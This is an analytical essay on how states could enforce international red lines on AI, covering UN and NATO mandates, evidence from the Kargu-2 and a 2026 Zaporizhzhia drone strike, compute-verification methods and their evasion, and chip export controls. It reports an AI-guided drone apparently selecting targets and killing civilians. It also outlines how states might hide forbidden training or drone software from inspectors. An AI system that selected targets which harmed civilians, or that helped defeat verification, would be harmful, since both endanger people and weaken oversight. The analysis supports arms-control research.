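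Voters know little about a distant crisis and may distrust the leader who wants to intervene. Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) argue in *Let's Get a Second Opinion* that an international body can give them an independent view. On this theory, approval should matter most when it comes from a body that seldom endorses wars or whose members disagree about most things. The Security Council fits that description better than NATO does.

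Hurd argues in *After anarchy* that the Council's influence comes from its authority. States that see an international organisation as legitimate defer to it, associate themselves with it and invoke its symbols. In a panel discussion reported in Diplomatic Courier's *The UN Legitimacy Series, Part IV* (2011), Hurd defined legitimacy as a belief in an institution's right to issue commands, and said the powerful lose much of their influence when that belief vanishes. The Council depends on legitimacy more than a national government does. Binder and Heupel point out that it lacks the means to enforce its own decisions, so even a binding mandate achieves little unless states choose to carry it out.

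### Whose approval moves the public?

In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect* (2004), Chapman and Reiter studied how far Americans rallied behind their president in every militarised dispute between 1945 and 2001. They found that Council support added as many as nine points to the president's approval rating, while actions by other UN organs and regional security organisations made no significant difference.

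Grieco and his co-authors tested the effect of endorsements in an experiment about an imagined American intervention in East Timor. Chu reports that joint approval by NATO and the Security Council raised support for the intervention by about 24 to 27 percentage points. Support rose among people who valued the endorsing organisation and among people who had little confidence in the president, as the second-opinion theory predicts. The experiment always varied the two endorsements together, so it could not separate their effects.

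Chu's surveys do separate the effect of NATO's approval from that of the Security Council's. In the first, 1,000 Americans read an invented news article about armed groups that had killed thousands of civilians in a foreign country. In every version the US government wanted to intervene, and the article varied only in whether NATO and the Council agreed. Support was 26.4 points higher when NATO alone approved than when both opposed the intervention. Adding the Council's approval to NATO's raised support by another 4.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

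| Survey | Respondents analysed | Effect of NATO approval | Effect of Council approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first | 1,000 | +26.4 points when NATO alone approves | +4.3 on top of NATO's (not significant) |
| United States, second | 408 | +15.7 on average | +6 on average |
| Japan | 7,852 | About +16 when NATO alone approves | About +7 when the Council alone approves |
| Egypt | 1,839 | Not significant | Not significant |

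The Japanese and Egyptian respondents judged an American intervention, not one by their own country. In Egypt, only the Arab League's approval made a significant difference, almost six points. Chu concludes that people look to organisations that represent their own group. For Americans and Japanese, that group is the community of democracies, which they see NATO as representing. For Egyptians, it is the Arab world.

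NATO also brings troops and money, so its approval might suggest that a war would cost less. Chu tested this by telling some respondents what an intervention would cost, how many lives it would save, and that no ground troops would be sent. NATO's approval raised support by 26.9 points among them and by 25.7 points among respondents who weren't told this, so cost explains little of the effect. However, the experiment compares approval with open opposition, and the effect would probably be smaller if it compared approval with silence.

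Older polls suggest the same pattern but are much weaker evidence. Chu found that 53% of Americans supported action in Kosovo, which NATO backed without the Council, and 57% in Bosnia, which both backed. Only 28% supported intervention in Rwanda in 1994 and 33% in Syria in 2013, when neither organisation had endorsed it. But Haiti in 1994 had a Council mandate and only 34% support. With seven cases and differently worded questions, any pattern could come from the particular countries involved.

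Chu's results on regional organisations contradict Chapman and Reiter's, partly because Chu measures support for an operation and Chapman and Reiter measure approval of the president, and a voter can support an operation without thinking better of the president who ordered it. Chapman and Reiter's records also begin in 1945, but NATO fought its first combat mission only in 1994, so the records contain very few NATO endorsements. Chu's experiments are the better guide to what causes public support for wars to rescue civilians, but they do not show how people would react to a punitive strike or an embargo.

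Politicians seem to share the public's preference. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 103 British members of parliament whether they would be more likely to support an intervention approved by NATO but not the Security Council, or the reverse. Of these, 47% chose the one with only NATO's approval and 21% chose the one with only the Council's. Presidents also mention international approval when they justify a war to the public. When George H. W. Bush announced the start of the Gulf War in 1991, he stressed that America was acting "in accord with United Nations resolutions" (Busby, Kafura and Monten 2020).

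### Illegality and vetoes

If people cared about legality for its own sake, learning that an unauthorised war is illegal should reduce their support for it. In another American survey, Chu told half the respondents that an intervention would be legal only with Council authorisation. This lowered support when NATO and the Council both opposed the war, but made almost no difference when NATO had approved it.

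International law has a larger effect in other studies. Chilton and Linos, in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, review American experiments in which information about international law or norms moved opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 points. In one, people were about 6% less likely to support torture after learning that torture would break the country's commitments. Results abroad are more mixed, and researchers have found some backlash in countries such as Israel and Turkey, where international law is highly politicised. Chilton and Linos also doubt whether shifts of this size lead governments to change their policies, since voters may not care enough about the issue.

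Which state casts the veto also matters. Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, found that a veto by an ally, such as Britain or France, reduced public support for an American military action, while an expected veto by a habitual opponent gave the public no new information. The surprise veto changed people's views on whether the action was legitimate, legal and in the American interest, but not their estimates of its cost or casualties.

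Chu also discusses an experiment in which Tago and Ikeda asked Japanese respondents about American military action. Support was about the same whether the Council approved the action unanimously, approved it with abstentions and some votes against, or was blocked by Russian and Chinese vetoes. Support was lower only when the United States had not sought approval. Tago and Ikeda think respondents gave the United States credit for trying to get approval. Chu thinks respondents were following democracies such as Britain and France and discounting Russia and China.

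On either reading, a Western coalition that wanted to punish State A for its autonomous drones would lose little public support at home if it asked the Council for approval and State A's arms supplier vetoed the request, provided the supplier was a rival of the coalition. Governments have nevertheless avoided such votes. NATO never asked the Council to approve the bombing of Yugoslavia, and in March 2003 the United States and Britain withdrew a draft resolution on Iraq that was heading for defeat. They probably feared how a failed vote would affect other governments and their own legal case, which public opinion experiments don't measure.

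### Consent and the limits of the experiments

Local consent, like foreign approval, can make an intervention look more legitimate. In *A Matter of Principle*, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) asked 3,360 Americans to judge ten scenarios each, in which the United States would rescue a minority in a fictional country from ethnic cleansing. The scenarios varied at random in whether the minority wanted help, how many civilians would die and how likely the rescue was to succeed. When respondents had to choose between scenarios, local consent raised support about as much as a better chance of success did, and it mattered even when no lives would be lost. High expected civilian casualties had a larger effect.

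None of these experiments concerned AI, and their results may not carry over. Their scenarios involved people in visible danger whom soldiers could save. An attack on State C's data centre over a breach of the agreed training limit would have no such people to save, and those living nearby would be unlikely to welcome it. Chu also expects an organisation's approval to matter less when voters think their own country's security is at stake. A government that persuaded its public that a forbidden model threatened them directly might not need anyone's endorsement to win support at home.

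### How governments respond

Researchers can't randomly assign mandates to governments, so the evidence on how states respond comes from comparing cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council authorised force, dozens of states joined the American-led coalition, and allies paid most of its costs. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without clear authorisation. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, France and Germany opposed the war, and the United States paid most of the costs.

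Comparing the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq exaggerates the effect of a mandate. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and governments would have opposed that with or without a resolution. In 2003 many governments thought the war was a mistake, which is also why the Council did not approve it. A mandate partly reflects support that already exists. It adds to that support when a government needs legal cover before it can act, or when a resolution makes sanctions binding on states that would otherwise have stayed out.

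### Kosovo: a war without a mandate

In 1998 Serbian forces were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, and driving civilians from their homes. The Council demanded a ceasefire that September but did not authorise force, and Russia and China made clear they would not allow it. After peace talks failed, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, starting on 24 March 1999. Serbian forces expelled hundreds of thousands more Albanians during the bombing, then withdrew.

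Two days into NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn it as a breach of the UN Charter. Only China and Namibia voted with Russia for the draft. Twelve members voted against it, including seven from outside NATO, among them Brazil, Malaysia and Gabon. India, which had sponsored the draft but was not a Council member, replied that governments representing half of humanity opposed the attack. The vote recorded how Council members judged this war, whereas India was counting the people whose governments rejected it.

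In 2000, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which Sweden's government had initiated, called NATO's war illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The commission thought this gap between law and legitimacy should not last, and proposed principles to govern future interventions.

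In 2005 all UN members accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council if a state manifestly failed to do so. The Kosovo war helped establish this norm, but governments declined to endorse NATO's enforcement of it without the Council's authorization. The Group of 77 had already rejected a right of humanitarian intervention in 2000.

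When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, his list of Western violations began with NATO's bombing of Belgrade without a Security Council mandate. Russia would probably have invaded anyway, but the Kosovo precedent made it easier to accuse its critics of double standards.

### Libya: a mandate and its use

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Libya, and within weeks they were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. Chu notes that American policymakers, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, regarded international authorisation as necessary for intervening. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone on 12 March, which made it harder for Russia and China to object. Five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It authorised "all necessary measures"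 to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force.

American, British and French forces began the attack on 19 March, the day before an African Union delegation had planned to fly to Tripoli to mediate. They soon stopped Gaddafi's advance on Benghazi. But in April Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that Libya had no future with Gaddafi in power, and NATO continued to bomb his forces as the rebels moved on the capital. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change. Chu notes that Libya might count as a war that only NATO approved, because the resolution arguably did not cover the strikes that brought down the government.

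Some states that had voted for the Libya resolution or abstained felt misled. South Africa, which had voted yes, accused NATO of going beyond the resolution. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft that condemned the Syrian government's violence and did not authorise force, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as the reason for caution. Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. The next month Brazil proposed a principle of "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would monitor those who used force on its behalf and hold them to account.

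Libya was not the only reason for the vetoes over Syria, since Russia had an ally and a naval facility there that it would have had reason to protect anyway. The Council has continued to mention the responsibility to protect in its resolutions, mostly to remind governments of their own duties, but since Libya it has not authorised force against a functioning government to protect that government's people. The Libya mandate made the intervention lawful and popular at the start, but its broad wording let the states doing the bombing decide what it meant. It also had no end date, so members who regretted it could not withdraw it over an American, British or French veto.

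### The case against self-appointed enforcers

Critics of enforcement without a mandate often object first that it is selective. When governments were debating strikes on Syria in 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked in Duck of Minerva why they would defend the taboo on chemical weapons while tolerating deliberate attacks on civilians, which break a more basic rule. She suspected that powerful governments were protecting their own interests, because poison gas can blow back on its users and weak actors can use it against strong ones. She drew on Ward Thomas, who argues that states are more likely to restrict weapons that narrow the gap between strong and weak.

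If Thomas is right, powerful states will readily enforce a red line against AI models that help small groups make biological weapons, and neglect one against autonomous weapons that their own armies want. A reader of Carpenter's post offered a more charitable explanation for selective enforcement. Chemical attacks are rare and fairly easy to identify, so governments can punish them consistently, whereas armies kill civilians so often that no state could enforce a rule against it everywhere. This is a fair defence of choosing which rules to enforce, but it does not justify punishing a rival and excusing an ally for breaking the same rule.

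Hypocrisy is a more personal charge, that the enforcer itself breaks the rule or refuses to be bound by it. Britain could answer it in its campaign against the slave trade because it had already given up the trade itself. The United States had a weaker answer in February 2011, when it voted to refer Libya to the International Criminal Court, which it has never joined. A mandate can also contain a double standard. The Libya resolution exempted people from non-member states other than Libya, including Americans, from the Court's jurisdiction over operations there.

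An enforcer's hypocrisy gives other governments a reason to stay out, and perhaps to question the rule itself, even though it does not excuse the violation. State A's drones would be just as dangerous if its accuser were building similar ones. The enforcer's most convincing response is to accept the same limit and let others check that it complies.

Great powers are privileged within the Council as well as in coalitions that bypass it. African governments point out that much of the Council's work concerns their continent, which has no permanent seat, and in 2005 the African Union demanded two such seats with a veto. *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* warns that unlawful conduct by permanent members can undermine the Council's own authority. A government in Africa or Asia that considers the Council unfair can still oppose a Western coalition's strikes, perhaps because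 it prefers a flawed body in which it has some voice to a coalition in which it has none.

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, gave the strongest reply in 1999. He asked whether a coalition ready to defend Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994 should have stood aside if the Council had not authorised it in time. He also asked those who welcomed the Kosovo war whether it would set a precedent for interventions without clear criteria. Chu quotes both questions. Annan did not resolve the tension between them.

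Rwanda is a poor example of the veto preventing intervention, because no coalition of states was ready to act and blocked by a veto. The Council cut the UN force there to a few hundred soldiers during the genocide, mainly because governments did not want to risk more. When France offered troops in June 1994, the Council approved. Kosovo and Syria are better examples, since a veto or the threat of one stood in the way of states willing to act. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, which embarrasses the state that cast it but does not provide a mandate.

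Annan's first question is persuasive because people were being murdered while governments deliberated. It is a much weaker argument for a coalition acting against State B, whose AI system has launched nothing, or State C, whose model has harmed nobody. In those cases, enforcers would be asking other governments to trust a forecast, and governments that remember the 2003 claims about Iraq's weapons will want someone other than the accuser to confirm it.

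### Regional bodies as a middle course

Regional organisations can act faster than a divided Council and represent more states than a coalition of allies. The UN Charter still requires them to get Council authorisation before taking enforcement action. The African Union accepted this in 2005, but added that in urgent cases approval could come after the fact. In 1990 the West African economic community, ECOWAS, had already sent troops into Liberia's civil war without a mandate, and the Council later commended its efforts.

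The Gambia is the clearest success. Yahya Jammeh lost the presidential election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. ECOWAS threatened to remove him, the Council backed its efforts to settle the crisis by political means first, and the elected president, Adama Barrow, asked for help. Troops crossed the border in January 2017, and Jammeh went into exile with almost no fighting.

ECOWAS failed in Niger. After a coup there in July 2023, it imposed heavy sanctions and threatened force but never used it. Niger's military rulers joined those of Mali and Burkina Faso in leaving ECOWAS in January 2025, and complained that it had become a threat to its members. Regional enforcement had the advantage that its targets had accepted the rules, but they could also withdraw that acceptance.

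Chu's Egyptian survey suggests that a regional body's approval can persuade a public when approval from NATO or the Security Council does not. But giving approval does not necessarily commit the body to supporting what follows. In March 2011, the Arab League's secretary-general, Amr Moussa, criticised the bombing of Libya one day after it began, saying that it went beyond the no-fly zone the League had requested.

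Yugoslavia had never joined NATO or accepted its authority, so NATO in Kosovo was not a regional body of this kind. The same would be true of a Western alliance that punished China over AI, or a Chinese-led group that punished the United States. No regional organisation that can enforce rules on its members includes both countries. The dozen states that signed the training limit with State C are closer to the West African model, because State C agreed to the rule they would enforce and can take part in the consultations.

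## Can anyone prove that an AI red line was crossed?

States that have all accepted a rule, like the dozen that signed the training limit with State C, still have to establish whether one of them broke it. Someone has to define the forbidden act, detect it, attribute it to a state, and convince other governments without exposing intelligence sources. Weakness at any step lowers the chance of punishment in the earlier deterrence calculation. Chemists can find sarin in a soil sample and agree on what it is, but a forbidden act involving AI usually takes place in software and leaves no such residue.

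### Defining the forbidden act

Many governments want weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013, but states have never agreed on what it means. The US Defense Department instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not oblige a person to approve each strike. In 2018 China proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that hardly any weapon meets, because it covers only those that, among other things, no human controls at any stage and nobody can stop after launch.

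The difficulty is older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, circles over an area for up to nine hours and dives onto any radar it detects. In an article from The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, says some people call such "loitering munitions" autonomous weapons and others do not. A definition broad enough to cover the Harpy could also cover land mines, which nobody aims at a particular victim.

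A violator can exploit this vagueness. State A could give its drone operators two seconds to approve each attack. If they approved everything, its critics would have to show that the approval was a formality, which would require records that only State A holds.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many news reports in 2021 named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, as possibly the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo for the Security Council, reported that remotely piloted aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating fighters and supply convoys. The panel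 said operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link.

The panel covered the drone's autonomy in a few lines of a 548-page document, without a footnote. In its list of embargo violations, it described the same drone as a loitering munition. Its task was to establish who had supplied the drone, and it named Turkey. It did not need to know who or what had picked the targets to do that.

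A complaint about autonomous weapons would need evidence that the panel did not provide. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher at the University of Maryland, told The New York Times (*A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, 2021) that someone had clearly used the Kargu-2 in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether the drone had selected targets autonomously or harmed anyone while doing so. He thought the panel had heavily implied both. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations objected that the panel had not explained how much control people kept. McDonald pointed out that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to link any casualty to one weapon.

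The drone's manufacturer, STM, had advertised that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously or manually and could recognise vehicles and people. After the panel's findings became news, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Neither statement settles the matter, because an arms maker has reason to exaggerate such a feature to buyers and play it down in public. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in both modes because autonomy is a matter of programming, so examining the drone from outside would not settle it either.

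Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the legal issue is whether the drone could distinguish fighters from civilians and spare people who were wounded or surrendering, not whether it carried out the first autonomous killing. This ability mattered in Libya because the drones were chasing a retreating force. The panel recorded other violations of humanitarian law but did not say whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 unlawfully. Under Nasu's test, proof that a drone attacked autonomously would not establish a breach of existing law, and an accuser could prove a war crime without it.

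### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had much more evidence in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small winged drone, hit a wall near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the conclusions that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team drew from the wreckage of this drone and others that attacked the city. They believed people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

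| Evidence | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas, and none of the roughly six in the group sent radio signals | No pilot was steering them by radio | Whether the software chose a target or followed preset coordinates |
| A Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image recognition | The drone could have recognised objects | Whether it used this ability to choose a target |
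| Terrain images stored on the computer | The drone could navigate by landmarks | How it chose what to hit |
| Code listing the types of object that the drone had learned to attack | The software could select a target at the site | Whether outside experts would read the code in the same way |

The code matters most, because the other items would also fit a drone that flies itself to a fixed point. But the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of the code. The officials showed New York Times reporters debris from two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the computers inside were its own. That outside check covered the hardware, not the code. The independent Russian outlet Meduza also noted that wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in *NYT* (2026).

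Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But it is weak evidence of whether the AI or a person chose this target. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile in August, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Many drones use AI only to steer themselves onto a target that a pilot has already selected.

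The Ukrainian account is probably right, since the missing antennas rule out a radio pilot and the officials' description of the code explains how the drone could operate without one. But Ukraine is at war with the state it accuses and is also testing self-targeting weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. If the claim is true, no outsider detected the killings for about two years.

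Even if the Ukrainians are right about every fact, governments could disagree about whether Russia crossed a red line. People chose the petrol station, and Bondar says the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, as Newsbeast reports in *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. Under the ICRC's definition, the drone would still be an autonomous weapon because its user did not choose the specific target. It would not fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since its makers had trained it to attack tanks. But it would have broken the limits the ICRC proposes for all other autonomous weapons, such as keeping them away from civilians. A deliberate attack on a civilian petrol station is already a war crime, whether a person or a machine picks the specific target.

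Repetition can make a claim look more certain than the evidence justifies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) lists the strike among the first "confirmed" cases of its kind. The summary is based on press coverage, and the OECD says that entries in the monitor do not represent its official views.

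### Software that changes and attackers who hide

Ukraine was lucky that some of the drones failed to explode and that nobody had encrypted the computer. Russia could encrypt the next version, or program it to erase its memory on landing. State A could update its whole fleet before inspectors arrived, so that every drone they tested required approval before attacking.

State B could do the same with its nuclear command network by disconnecting the AI system for an inspection and reconnecting it afterwards. Nuclear inspectors have been able to rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them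 apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent test for AI. Researchers are studying how trained models reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

When AI agents break into foreign networks, identifying the responsible state may be the hardest step, unlike at Zaporizhzhia, where nobody had to ask which country launched the drone. An agent might run on rented servers in one country, use a model built in another and follow instructions from a third. A state is responsible for the actions of its own officials, but for those of private groups only if it instructs, directs or controls them. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice refused to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the rebels it supported, because nobody had shown that it had effective control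 of those operations. Similarly, government funding for State C's laboratory might not be enough to make the state responsible. An agreement can avoid this problem by making each state responsible for any training on its territory, whoever carries it out.

### What outsiders can see of a training run

A large training run lasts for months and is much harder to hide than code in a drone. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, along with its cooling equipment and power lines. Customs records and manufacturers' sales data show where many of the chips went, and electricity use gives a rough idea of how heavily they are used.

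A rough calculation shows what an inspector would be looking for. Suppose that an agreement limits training to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. If it reaches 40% of that speed in practice, the limit corresponds to:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip

The limit is about 2.9 million chip-days, so 25,000 chips would reach it in about 116 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 35 megawatts, enough to stand out on a power grid. But if State C spread them over 25 sites of 1,000 chips, each site would draw only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,000 American homes. Training across distant sites is slower and harder, though methods are improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that,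 because of distributed training, inspectors may have to monitor centres with only hundreds of chips.

Outsiders cannot see the algorithms, the training data or the purpose of the work. The same computers may train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and a government that controls the building can make the two hard to tell apart. State C's agreement limits what a model can do, while power use shows at most how much computation went into it. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation. Even a perfectly verified limit on computation would therefore need a separate judgment about whether it still covered the dangerous models, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

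Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into checking that a state's declarations are true and checking that they are complete. To check completeness, inspectors must account for all the computing in known data centres and find any hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six methods, any one of which could in principle be enough to verify compliance if states implemented it fully.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
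|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate total use and re-run part of the declared work on trusted chips | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
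| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Loyal staff may keep silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | Staff may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other governments find it hard to check |

The last three methods need little preparation. The technical ones would give more precise answers, but many of the devices are still unbuilt or untested, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them unless substantial further research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the more effective methods would take at least two years to develop, which means mid-2027 at the earliest, even if work had begun as soon as the paper came out.

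Better technology would not remove the fear that inspections help an enemy, which Iran has voiced about nuclear inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects AI to make the problem worse, since better analysis of a data centre's records would reveal more secrets as well as more violations.

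Proof may also come too late. A nuclear inspector who finds enriched uranium can still seal it, but if State C's rivals prove their case after the training run has ended, the laboratory may already have copied the finished model to computers elsewhere.

### What the United States claimed about Iraq

Of the methods in the table, intelligence is the easiest for a coalition without a mandate to use today. The Iraq war shows what can happen when other governments have to take that intelligence on trust. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons and that he had "solid sources" for every statement. The accusations proved unfounded.

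| American claim | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons | The main source, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, later admitted that he had made the story up |
| Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges | The tubes were for artillery rockets, as experts at the US Energy Department had thought |
| Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, as President George W. Bush had said in January | Documents about a purchase from Niger were forgeries |
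| Iraq held at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; only old, mostly degraded munitions remained |

UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the Council that the Niger documents were not authentic and that his staff had found no sign that the tubes were for centrifuges. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said his work would take months more. The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March. A team of more than 1,000 people then searched Iraq, and its final findings in 2004 confirmed that the stockpiles did not exist. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

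Secrecy had kept the mistakes from being caught. American analysts had never questioned Curveball themselves, because German intelligence controlled access to him, and other governments knew even less. The inspectors could refute the claims about documents and metal tubes, which they could examine, but they could not quickly disprove a story about mobile laboratories. A claim that State C is secretly training a forbidden model on scattered chips would be similarly hard to disprove.

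The error made later accusations harder to believe. In August 2013, David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support action against the Syrian government over the sarin attack at Ghouta. The accusation was correct, but he acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, faced the same doubts in February 2022, when he told the Security Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Russia invaded a week later. Anyone could check that forecast by waiting a few days, but a government warning of an uncontrollable AI model could not ask others to wait and see.

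### Independent investigators

The remedy is to have someone other than the accuser establish the facts. Chemical weapons inspection is the most developed example. The inspectors' organisation sends samples to at least two accredited laboratories and records everyone who handles them. Its attribution team names a culprit only when it has "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than criminal courts use. The process is slow, and it took almost five years to name the Syrian air force as responsible for the Douma attack.

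Investigators do not need the Security Council's approval to begin. Since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has been able to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks at any member state's request, under a procedure the General Assembly created. A team he sent under this procedure confirmed within four weeks that rockets had carried sarin to Ghouta. The team had no authority to name the attacker, but it published the rockets' angles of impact, which others used to argue about the launch site.

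Victim states can also investigate together. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a joint team. The team traced the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade. Russia vetoed a proposed UN tribunal, but a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022, more than eight years after the crash.

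AI has no comparable body. The scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly set up in 2025 assesses research and does not investigate incidents. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion article published after the Zaporizhzhia strike, called for shared definitions, incident reports, forensic expertise and the authority to investigate. Daley proposes that the United States and China agree to warn each other of large training runs, which is more modest than a cap. He suggests a jointly run technical secretariat that would receive records of chip use and request access when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

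A small forensic team could start investigating weapons without a new treaty. The Human Rights Council already has a commission of inquiry on Ukraine, which concluded in 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson were crimes against humanity. It relied partly on videos from the drones' cameras that Russian units and their supporters had posted online. Drones that transmit nothing leave no such footage, so investigators would need the wreckage. They could copy the recovered software onto an identical computer, show it pictures of petrol stations, lorries and people, and record what it selected. Ukraine could hand over the modules from Zaporizhzhia for this test without Russia's consent. The test would show what the software could do, but not whether anyone had switched on target selection for a particular flight.

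State B and State C could refuse to let anyone in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach, which is easy to prove, and that states may also take refusal as a sign of a hidden violation, as they do with nuclear inspections. That inference can be wrong, as it was in Iraq. American officials read Saddam Hussein's evasions as proof that he had weapons, but the search team found after the war that he had been evasive partly to keep Iran afraid of weapons he no longer had.

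## Can states enforce AI red lines through chips and market access?

Proof matters less when a government acts through its own trade. It can stop selling chips or keep a product off its market without convincing anyone else that a red line was crossed. Refusing to trade is often retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation.

Chip controls are possible because very few companies supply the world. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the processors that train advanced models outside China. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a US licence requirement can stop a sale between two other countries. States with large markets can also set conditions on access to them.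 A company that wants European customers has to accept European rules, wherever it built its product.

### American chip controls since 2022

US chip controls are meant to keep advanced AI from China's military and preserve the American lead. They do not enforce any red line. The rules have changed often, as described in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*, a Reuters explainer in Business Standard.

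| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China |
| October 2023 | Added chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, and sales to Chinese companies abroad |
| January 2025 | Extended licensing to the whole world, under President Joe Biden |
| May 2025 | Announced, under President Donald Trump, that it would not enforce the worldwide rule |
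| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

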